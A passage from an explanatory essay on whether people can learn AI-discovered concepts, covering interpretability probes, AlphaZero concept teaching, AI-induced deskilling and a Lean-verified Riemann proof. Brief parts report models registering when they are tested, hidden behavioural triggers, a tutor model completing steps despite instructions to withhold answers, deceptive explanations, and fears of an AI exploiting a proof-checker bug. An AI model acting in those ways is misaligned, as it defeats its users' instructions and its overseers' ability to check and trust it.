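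The probes may also be at fault. The most accurate kind reads only the activations for the token that represents the move, and the concept could be stored elsewhere. A more flexible probe that reads all 79 tokens at once also lost accuracy in the deeper layers, but it did worse than the simpler probe throughout. For central pawn play in standard chess, it scored 67%, against 86% for the simpler probe. It could read everything the simpler probe could, so it failed to use information it had. One likely reason is that it had only 1,500 positions to learn from, with about 81,000 numbers for each.

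Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a form of chess in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. Probes trained on standard chess were between 1 and 12 percentage points less accurate on these positions, which they interpret as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. They may be right, since the network also plays Chess960 at closer to an amateur level. But failing to recognise a familiar concept in an unfamiliar position doesn't show that the network has concepts people lack.

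The study tested only for six human concepts, so it could show that they became harder to detect but not what, if anything, replaced them. It would be stronger evidence for machine-only concepts if it had isolated a particular pattern in the deeper layers and shown that changing it altered the network's moves.

### Do different models arrive at the same concepts?

If separately trained models divide the world into the same categories, those categories are less likely to be accidents of training. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that models converge on a shared statistical representation of reality as they become more capable, even when some are trained on images and others on text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

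One test uses 1,024 captioned pictures. A vision model processes the pictures and a language model processes the captions. For each item, researchers list the ten others with the most similar activations in each model, then count how many appear on both lists. If four do, the overlap is 40%, whereas chance would give about 1%. The overlap tends to be greater for more capable language models. Global measures compare the similarities between all the items at once rather than only between close neighbours.

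Gröger, Wen and Brbić argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that model size inflates the global measures. Models with longer lists of activations look more alike by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances to score well. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which captions went with which pictures and measuring how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. Across 204 pairs of models, the correction reduced the correlation between one global measure and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for overlap between neighbours stayed near 0.85. They instead propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models come to agree on which things are close neighbours but not on the distances between them.

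Researchers still disagree about whether models converge globally. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that models also share a global structure, a tree of links that joins all the items, if the measure doesn't depend on exact distances. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that about 88% of the links these trees share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this is mostly the local result again. But they also find that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues can remove a global trend, because it is applied to the best match across layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend with language-model size kept its direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

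*Xeno-Interpretability* points out that even if models converged completely, people might not understand the shared concepts, because two models could both use a distinction that people lack. If three firms separately built hospital planners and all three planners developed Q, the health authority would have better reason to think that Q tracked something real, but its staff would be no closer to saying what it was. The tests also use ordinary pictures and captions, which people can already sort, so they reveal little about areas where people have no useful categories.

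### How much of a model's activity can people put into words?

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have tried to translate activations directly into language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of a language model. The first receives a single activation, h, and describes it in about 500 tokens or fewer. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation, producing an estimate ĥ. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which the researchers score as

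1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The pair scores 0.3 to 0.4 after some initial practice on written summaries and reaches 0.6 to 0.8 with further training.

So written English can convey most of the variation in the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a private code invented by the two copies. Some evidence also suggests that the model uses what the descriptions mention. When Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, the description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, turned the edit into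 a change in the activation and applied it, which changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

The descriptions usually get the general theme right, but they also contain many false details. Even a description that tracks a real state can be wrong about what that state means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of Claude's activations mentioned testing more often when Claude was being tested, and less often when the researchers made the test more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the results would be the same if the state only registered how artificial the prompt looked.

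Natural language autoencoders also have a version of the problem with labels, because they can only output language. If the first copy received a machine-only concept, it would still write English sentences about the closest familiar concepts. The concept might be in the 20 to 40% of the variation that the descriptions fail to recover, but that remainder could also consist of noise, or of details that don't fit into 500 tokens, so it doesn't measure the size of X. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a model may be unable to put some information into words. Their example is a model that may be unable to describe a hidden trigger for some behaviour, even though other methods can detect it.

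Ordinary words can describe some of the information that models fail to report. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on hidden attributes of texts, such as the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text itself. It had information about the texts that it failed to report when asked directly.

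Another Anthropic method, the Jacobian lens, seems to give a much lower estimate of how much can be put into words. According to Anthropic, the lens finds, for each word in Claude's vocabulary, the pattern of activity that makes Claude more likely to use that word later. Researchers calculate how a small change to the activations in one layer would affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and average the effect over a thousand prompts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses "J-space" to mean the activity that a small number of these word patterns, usually no more than 25, can account for. The J-space never makes up more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

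That small share is very important for reasoning. When researchers gave Claude a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the pattern for "spider" appeared in the J-space, although the word was in neither the sentence nor the answer. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

At least some of the other 90% evidently represents concepts that people already have. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the J-space pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said that the passage was in French, but when asked to continue it, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish, so it was evidently using information about the language from outside the J-space. In another experiment, Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width and broke them in about the right place, but no numbers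 appeared in the J-space. When asked how long a line was, it answered "46", and numbers did appear. Claude can therefore put at least some of the activity outside the J-space into words when a question calls for it. The lens also has patterns only for single tokens, so it may miss the many familiar concepts that take several tokens to write.

The 10% and the 60 to 80% are therefore compatible. The first is the share that a few single words can account for, and the second is the share that one language model can recover from a passage written by another. Neither measures how much of Claude's activity people understand. The lens also lends some support to a mundane reading of the chess results, because in Claude's last few layers the patterns for intermediate ideas give way to patterns for the next word. If a chess network's last layers similarly shift to representing its next move, strategic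 concepts would become harder to detect there.

Claude and Qwen learned mostly from human writing, so, as expected, much of what they represent has a human name. An AI that learned to plan hospitals from admissions records, or by working with other AIs, would be less likely to share human categories. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes experiments in which AI agents trained together on a task and performed almost perfectly using signals that people found hard to interpret. In another experiment, agents began with human language but drifted away from it when training rewarded them only for doing the task, unless the researchers added constraints on grammar and meaning. These agents may not have had concepts that people lack, because strange signals can stand for ordinary things. But the experiments suggest that how far future systems share human concepts will depend partly on how developers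 train them.

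## Can people learn what AI has found, and keep what they know?

People may be able to learn a useful concept that an AI has and they lack. Whether they learn it soon enough depends on how well the AI can teach it and whether they keep the skills needed to learn it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the program for ideas that top players did not already have, then tried to teach some of these ideas to four grandmasters.

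AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that uses the network to explore how the game might continue. In each position, the search finds a preferred line of play and some worse ones. The researchers assumed that AlphaZero often prefers a line because it contains more of some concept, such as active pieces, and that the concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. They looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfies

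v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every move t,

where z⁺(t) is the network's activations after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻(t) is its activations after t moves of a worse line. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results, which gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. Many lists of weights pass this test, so the researchers took the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which makes most of them zero. When a plan seemed to work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

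Many of the vectors represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, with Elo ratings 75 points apart, chose different moves, because these positions were more likely to involve something the program learned late in training.

They also required each concept to be teachable to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. The search for a suitable student eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

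To test for novelty, the researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its vector more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters. The novelty test is indirect, because grandmasters might know an idea but rarely reach positions where they can use it.

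The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, but with no explanation in words and no sign of which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

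| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 points |

Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, including those in the middle phase, which repeated the puzzles from the first. The fourth player's reported gain matches a score of 7 out of 16, but a score of 7 out of 15 would be a gain of 9 percentage points.

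Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If each concept is treated as one data point, eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice that, so the improvement is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

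The cause of the improvement is less clear, because no control group of grandmasters spent the same time on other difficult puzzles. The researchers acknowledge that the lesson may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves, though they think this is less likely with players who routinely do so anyway. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

One of the successes illustrates what the players learned. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king enough for White to give up the queen later for two lesser pieces, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost the game. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever" and explained why it worked. The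 grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

Chess players have long known about provoking pawn weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but combining the two, and judging that the combination applied in this position, was new. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from human players mainly in which concepts it treats as relevant. It gives less weight to the value of the pieces and more to space and activity.

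The preprint also describes a failure with a concept that involved accepting less material in return for space. Before the lesson, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept. In a later puzzle, he or she rejected AlphaZero's plan of advancing a pawn because Black could reply with a rook move to try to keep the extra material. In AlphaZero's analysis, that reply left the rook badly placed, and White could keep advancing the pawn to break up Black's position. Grandmasters also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

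The study is good evidence that experts can learn at least some of what a superhuman system has discovered, even from a few examples. It doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge they could learn, because the researchers kept only concepts that passed a teachability test. The pupils were also among the best in the world at a game with quick and exact feedback. The invented health authority has no planners nearly as good as its AI, and it may take years to find out whether moving beds inland was the right decision.

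### A strategy that outlasted the machines

A society may lose an idea even if a few experts learn it. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would pass on a machine's strategy after the machine was gone.

The 1,155 participants played a game on networks of 12 nodes joined by links. Each player had ten moves, and gained or lost points by following a link on each move. A player who always took the best immediate reward could earn up to 2,000 points. The largest rewards, 400 points each, were available only after at least three losses of 50, so a player who accepted those losses early could earn up to 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650 points.

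The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations were all human. The other fifteen started with three machine players and five people, and their later generations were all human. The machines had practised on 1,000 networks in the five minutes people needed to practise on six. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing which were machines. They watched that player's moves, copied them and tried the same networks themselves, then played new networks for the next generation to watch.

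In nine of the fifteen mixed populations, people used the machines' strategy in every later generation. In the other six, it appeared at first but died out. Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, about 30 to 50% of people in each generation wrote that they deliberately accepted losses. They evidently did more than copy moves, since they could also apply the strategy to networks they had never seen.

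Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to have a lasting effect on human practice. The discovery must be hard enough that people rarely make it on their own, people must be able to learn it and pass it on, and they must be able to see that it works better. In their pilot experiments, people found simple strategies without help but could not learn or pass on strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves.

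Passing a strategy from person to person is difficult, as a rough calculation shows. If each person has a 70% chance of learning it from the last, the chance that it is passed on four times in a row is 0.7⁴, or 24%. At 95% per step, the chance is 81%. A population can do better than a single chain because several people learn at once and newcomers can choose the best teacher. In the researchers' computer simulation, including machines in the population helped people adopt a hard-to-find strategy when learners copied the most successful player, but not when they copied someone at random.

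Their contrasting example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program that predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level. They write that its discoveries have not yet given people new intuitions. They classify it as a discovery that people cannot learn or preserve, although people may still learn from it.

The winning strategy in the game was to accept some early losses to reach larger rewards later, and everyone already had the concepts needed to understand it. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people can keep an idea they would almost never have thought of, but it provides little evidence about concepts that only machines have. The health authority would also have trouble meeting the third condition. Players in the game could compare average scores after a few minutes, but a region that adopts one ten-year hospital plan never finds out how the alternatives would have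 done.

### Can an AI that knows something teach it?

In 1988 Michie, who also proposed the "human window", set out three criteria for machine learning. The weak criterion requires only that a system make better predictions as it receives more data. The strong criterion also requires it to express what it has learned in explicit symbols. The ultra-strong criterion requires it to teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying the same data alone.

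The ultra-strong criterion is useful because it measures what people can do after a lesson, rather than how clear they found it. Muggleton and colleagues (2018) tested it in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, using a system called Metagol that learns logical definitions from examples. People who saw only the examples could not work out a relation between the items, but people who received Metagol's definition could apply it correctly. So some ideas are hard for people to discover but easy to use once someone has stated them. Another of their experiments found that comprehension was affected both by a definition's complexity and by invented concepts without meaningful names. Q is such a name, and nobody can replace it with a meaningful one without knowing what Q measures.

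By Michie's standard, the AlphaZero study is incomplete, because it has no comparison group of players who studied without AlphaZero's help.

AI models that are better at solving problems are not always better at teaching. In *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*, Quan Shi and colleagues (2025) had 118 people discuss with an AI how to solve problems, then carry out the solutions alone. People generally did better after talking to models with higher benchmark scores, with notable exceptions. Tests of AI tutors also suggest that problem-solving ability is not enough. *Is your multimodal large language model a good science tutor?* (2025) finds that models need some ability to solve science problems to tutor well, but that they need other skills too. In *CSTutorBench* (2026), one of the largest models tested, which specialised in writing code, scored only 52% as a programming tutor. A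 capable generalist model in the same benchmark kept completing the next step for the student, even when instructed to withhold answers. Neither tutoring test measured what human students learned.

Developers can train a model specifically to teach. *Sherpa* (2026) describes a model that prepares a solution, tutors a student over several exchanges and is rewarded for how much the student improves on a test. Human teachers preferred the trained model to the original in 79.6% of comparisons. However, the students in training were language models, and the teachers' preferences don't measure how much students learn. A lesson that works on a language model might be too long or too abstract for a hospital planner.

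Been Kim, one of the researchers on the AlphaZero study, and colleagues (2025) propose "agentic interpretability", in which a model talks with a person, works out what that person understands and adapts its explanations. Most interpretability research instead inspects a model from the outside. A planner might predict how Q would behave in an epidemic, and if she is wrong, the AI could use her mistake to choose the next example to show her. Kim and colleagues hope this will help people learn superhuman concepts instead of falling further behind.

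They also say the approach suits cooperative models and is less suitable when the stakes are high and a model might be deceptive. An AI that understands what a person believes could use that knowledge to make a false explanation convincing. Testing the planner on cases the AI had not chosen would be a partial safeguard. If she could predict its decisions there, she would have learned something about how it behaves, though perhaps not everything that matters. The method is hard to evaluate because the person's responses are part of it, so a conversation that works for one planner may not work for another.

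### Do people lose skills when AI helps them?

Experts may lose skills they stop using, and beginners may never acquire them. Some of the best clinical evidence about these risks comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancerous. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, discusses a study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before they started using AI routinely and in 22.4% after. Because the study compared results from before and after, other changes over the same period could have contributed to the drop. Sánchez treats the finding as a signal that needs further testing.

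A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They recorded how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. The last figure was not significantly different from the first once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors. The six experienced doctors' rate hardly changed, from 28.3% before AI to 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards.

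The trial can't rule out a small loss or a small lasting gain. The 95% confidence intervals for the odds of finding a growth afterwards, relative to the original odds, were 0.79 to 1.34 for the less experienced doctors and 0.76 to 1.12 for the experienced doctors. The decline that Budzyń and colleagues found corresponds to a ratio of about 0.73, just outside both ranges, although the two studies counted different growths. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. The doctors also aimed for only about 100 colonoscopies with AI, so years of use could have a different effect. Training with AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the records of six doctors and found that it improved the quality of their later work. With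 so few doctors, differences in ability could easily affect the result.

Experiments on learning can randomly assign people to use AI or not, which gives better evidence about cause. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants solved twelve fraction problems, with or without an AI that would give them the answers, and then three more on their own. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for the others. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and AI had helped some weak participants pass that threshold. In a second experiment, they instead excluded people based on a test taken before the AI was available, and the effect shrank from 0.45 to 0.20 standard deviations.

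Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. The half who had an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster on average, and they scored lower on a quiz about the library afterwards. Their average score was 17 percentage points lower, according to the figures in Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*.

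Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Students who could use AI did better on a test taken without it, both immediately and a week later, when they also wrote better unaided essays.

| Test without AI | Group that had AI | Group that did not |
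|---|---|---|
| Fractions, Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Programming library, Shen and Tamkin | 50% | 67% |
| Unfamiliar topic, same day, Contractor and Reyes | 63.5% | 56.3% |
| Unfamiliar topic, one week later, Contractor and Reyes | 53.9% | 50.0% |

One plausible reason for the difference is that the participants had different goals. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and that a test would follow. Shen and Tamkin told developers to finish as fast as they could. Most workplaces, including a hospital authority that has to approve 200 decisions a day, are closer to the second situation.

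How people use AI seems to matter too. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and identified six patterns of use. Average quiz scores ranged from 65 to 86% in the three patterns where people asked for explanations or worked through the concepts, and from 24 to 39% in the three where they handed more of the work to the AI. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%.

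These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect, because people chose how to use the AI. Participants who had access to it but reported not using it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group. Access to an unused AI is unlikely to improve someone's skill with fractions, so these participants were probably stronger or more motivated to begin with. The same could be true of those who asked for hints, although the groups had similar scores on the initial test.

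Other results are mixed. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), Wu, Belem and colleagues gave 124 people logic puzzles and let some of them spend points to reveal the location of one object. People without help sped up by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, while those who could get help for few points sped up by 1.32. This is weak evidence, since the difference met only a lenient test of significance and the groups' final accuracy was the same. The help also contained no explanation, so the study is little guide to how AI would work as a tutor. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Fan and colleagues with 117 people, in which ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to how much people learned.

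The experiment most relevant to oversight may be *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether people understand the work they have just done with an AI. In it, 54 computer science students were asked to build a small web game. Some had an AI agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write the code themselves. Students preferred the agent, and those who used it produced more accurate code, faster. But they knew less about what was in the code and what it did, by a large margin of more than 0.8 standard deviations. They could review every change the agent proposed, and it summarised its work for them, but this did not make up for not having written the code.

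Together, these studies suggest that people who use AI to get finished work often learn less than the quality of that work implies, but they don't show that AI generally makes people less skilled. None of them tested whether people can learn ideas that no human already has, and in most of the randomised experiments people had access to the AI for less than an hour.

### Can learning keep pace with discovery?

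Even with good teaching and no loss of skill, people could fall behind if an AI replaced its concepts quickly enough. A simple model shows what this depends on. Suppose a hospital planner has H hours a year to study the AI's concepts. Each takes h hours to learn and r hours a year to keep fresh, and the AI replaces each after U years. To keep S current concepts in mind, she has to learn S/U new ones each year, so

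H = S × (h/U + r), which gives S = H / (h/U + r).

Suppose someone has 300 hours a year to study AI's concepts, and each concept takes 40 hours to learn and 5 hours a year to maintain. They can keep up with about 33 concepts if each is replaced after ten years, 12 if each is replaced after two, and about 7 if each is replaced after one. These numbers are invented, and the model is optimistic because it ignores the time that passes before the person can use a concept. But it shows that the rate of replacement can matter as much as the difficulty of the concepts.

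Better teaching helps by reducing h. If it halved the learning time to 20 hours, the planner could again keep up with 12 concepts that each lasted only one year. If the AI then halved their lifetime again, the benefit would disappear unless teaching improved again. AI that is good at research might also be good at teaching, but the evidence on tutors suggests that this will not happen automatically. With these numbers, even if learning took no time, she could maintain only 60 concepts.

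Losing existing skills makes the problem worse, because people need those skills to learn new ones. The grandmasters could learn from a few of AlphaZero's moves because they had spent years studying chess. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, novices who used the agent wrote code as accurate as the experts' but understood less of it. If junior planners let the AI do the work from which their seniors learned the job, the authority could have excellent plans for a decade and then have nobody left who could be taught what Q means.

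The authority could reduce this risk by having trainees draw up some plans without the AI, and by requiring the AI to keep its concepts long enough for the staff to learn them. Some plans would then be worse or slower, and the AI would sometimes have to keep using a concept after finding a better one. Michie and Johnston were willing to accept a similar loss of performance, but a health authority would have to justify it to patients waiting for treatment now.

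## What can people do with a result they can check but not follow?

Staff who have no time to learn an AI's concepts may still be able to check its results. The clearest example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem dating from 1859, by a mathematician working with an AI in November 2026. Computers verified the proof within about a day, but nobody yet understands all of it.

### The proof of November 2026

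The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 equals the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. Mathematicians extend the function in a standard way to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function is zero at every negative even number. The hypothesis is that wherever else it is zero, the real part of s is ½.

Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that the hypothesis, if true, gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. There are 78,498 primes below a million, for example, and the standard estimate is about 78,628. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that, if the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to x is less than √x × ln x / (8π) once x reaches 2,657. For a million, that limit is about 550.

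Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November. He had found it with the company's model Claude, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). He released no paper with it, only 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step.

He withheld the version in ordinary prose because he thought it unreadable, and said it was more than 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that three days later he called this figure a joke and that the real length is 60,000 pages. A mathematician who read ten pages a day, 220 days a year, would need 114 years to read 250,000 pages and 27 years to read 60,000. One person could therefore read the proof within a career, though hardly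 anyone would plan to spend a career that way.

In a joint statement the next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, which human experts review. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO, the organisation behind the language, endorsed the statement.

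### What the computers checked

A theorem in Lean has two parts, a statement and a proof. In the first example in *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025), the statement is "2 = 2" and the proof comes after it. An author can write "sorry" in place of any missing part of a proof, and Lean will treat that part as finished. This is convenient in a long project, but one leftover "sorry" could invalidate the whole proof.

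Verifying the proof took several steps. The first was to compile it, which turns what the author wrote into a complete formal proof. This can require a large computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line formalisation of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The first machine ran out of memory, and the job eventually ran on one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In the Riemann case, Sutherland found that all 175,187 files compiled without errors (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

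The second step was to check the inferences. Lean's kernel, a small program, tests whether each inference follows the rules of Lean's logic. Other people have written independent checkers, and one of them, con-leche, checked about 1.5 million declarations (definitions and proved statements) in just over three minutes on Sutherland's machine.

Sutherland also listed every axiom, or unproved assumption, on which the result depends, and found only the three that Lean normally uses. These let mathematicians treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, choose an element from any nonempty collection, and treat equivalent objects as the same object. Lean records a leftover "sorry" as an extra axiom, so the list would have shown any that remained.

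Finally, the community put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Without this check, a theorem named after the Riemann hypothesis could have been about something else.

People still have to trust the checkers. In 2026, Lean's kernel had a bug that could have let a false proof through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in discoveries of such bugs as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner, who created con-leche, has not seen an AI try this unless someone asked it to.

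Using several checkers reduces the risk. If five checkers each had a 1% chance of accepting a particular false proof, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that all five would accept it would be one in ten billion. But their mistakes may not be independent, because they all implement the same logic. Con-leche and a second checker, con-ron, therefore come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false result, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

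*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had failed. This seems right about the steps of the proof, but the checkers can't verify that the theorem means what mathematicians think it means.

### What people still have to read

Suppose someone wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A prime p is a whole number greater than 1 that has no divisor d with d > 1 and d < p. By mistake, the person types d > p instead of d < p. No positive whole number has a divisor larger than itself, so every whole number greater than 1 now counts as prime. The theorem becomes trivial, since for any N, the numbers N + 2 and N + 4 are both "prime". Lean would rightly accept the proof, because it validly proves a true statement, but that statement isn't about primes.

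Some mistakes are less dangerous because they make the statement false. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but its kernel would reject any attempted proof. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove while it still looks right are more dangerous.

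The Riemann proof establishes five theorems, including versions of the hypothesis for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Their statements and the list of axioms take about 20 lines. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests these lines by removing one clause at a time. Mathlib's version of the original hypothesis is that every complex number at which zeta is zero, other than 1 and the negative even numbers, has a real part of ½. Without the clause about negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because zeta is zero at −2.

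The clause about 1 concerns a point where zeta has no value, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Mathlib's construction divides by zero at that point, and Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so zeta gets a meaningless value of about −0.977 there. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe this construction in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). When Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, the clause was missing, and two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. The clause makes no difference because the arbitrary value is not 0. If it had been 0, the statement without the clause would have been false for a reason that had nothing to do with primes.

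The 20 lines depend on definitions in Mathlib, such as the one for "riemannZeta". Sutherland's export of the five statements, with the parts of Mathlib they depend on, contains 51,692 declarations. Anyone who reads only the 20 lines is relying on the people who reviewed the rest. A later, shorter version of the proof uses identical statements but a different edition of Mathlib. Sutherland found that some lower-level definitions differed, and had not formally checked that the two versions were equivalent.

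The reading can be much harder than this. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has formally verified the classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 crucial lines of AI-generated definitions, and according to Xena, there is no known claim that anyone has checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the theorem has a proof, because most mistakes would have made the statement false. This evidence is reasonable but incomplete, because if a definition had accidentally excluded the hardest groups, the theorem would still be provable, and the proof would be easier.

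Sometimes people don't get as far as checking the definitions. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers of AI-generated mathematics, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said that it did. McBurnett downloaded all of the release's formal proofs and confirmed that they were internally consistent, but admitted to understanding none of them.

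### Using a result without understanding it

A result that people can only check is still useful. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a test of whether a number n is prime. Eric Bach later showed that if the hypothesis also holds for Dirichlet L-functions, it is enough to run the test with every base up to 2(ln n)², which is at most about 106,000 trials for a 100-digit number. The new proof covers those functions, so anyone can now rely on this version of the test without understanding any of the proof. Mathematicians already had another reliable test that doesn't need the hypothesis, but it is slower.

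People who can check a proof but not follow it can't take the argument further. Suppose a number theorist wants to know whether the same method would work for another family of functions. If she understood the proof, she could look for the step that fails, but if she had only checked it, she would have to ask an AI for another proof and then check that too. She would be much like the chess masters who faced Thompson's endgame table, who could look up another position but still not know the strategy.

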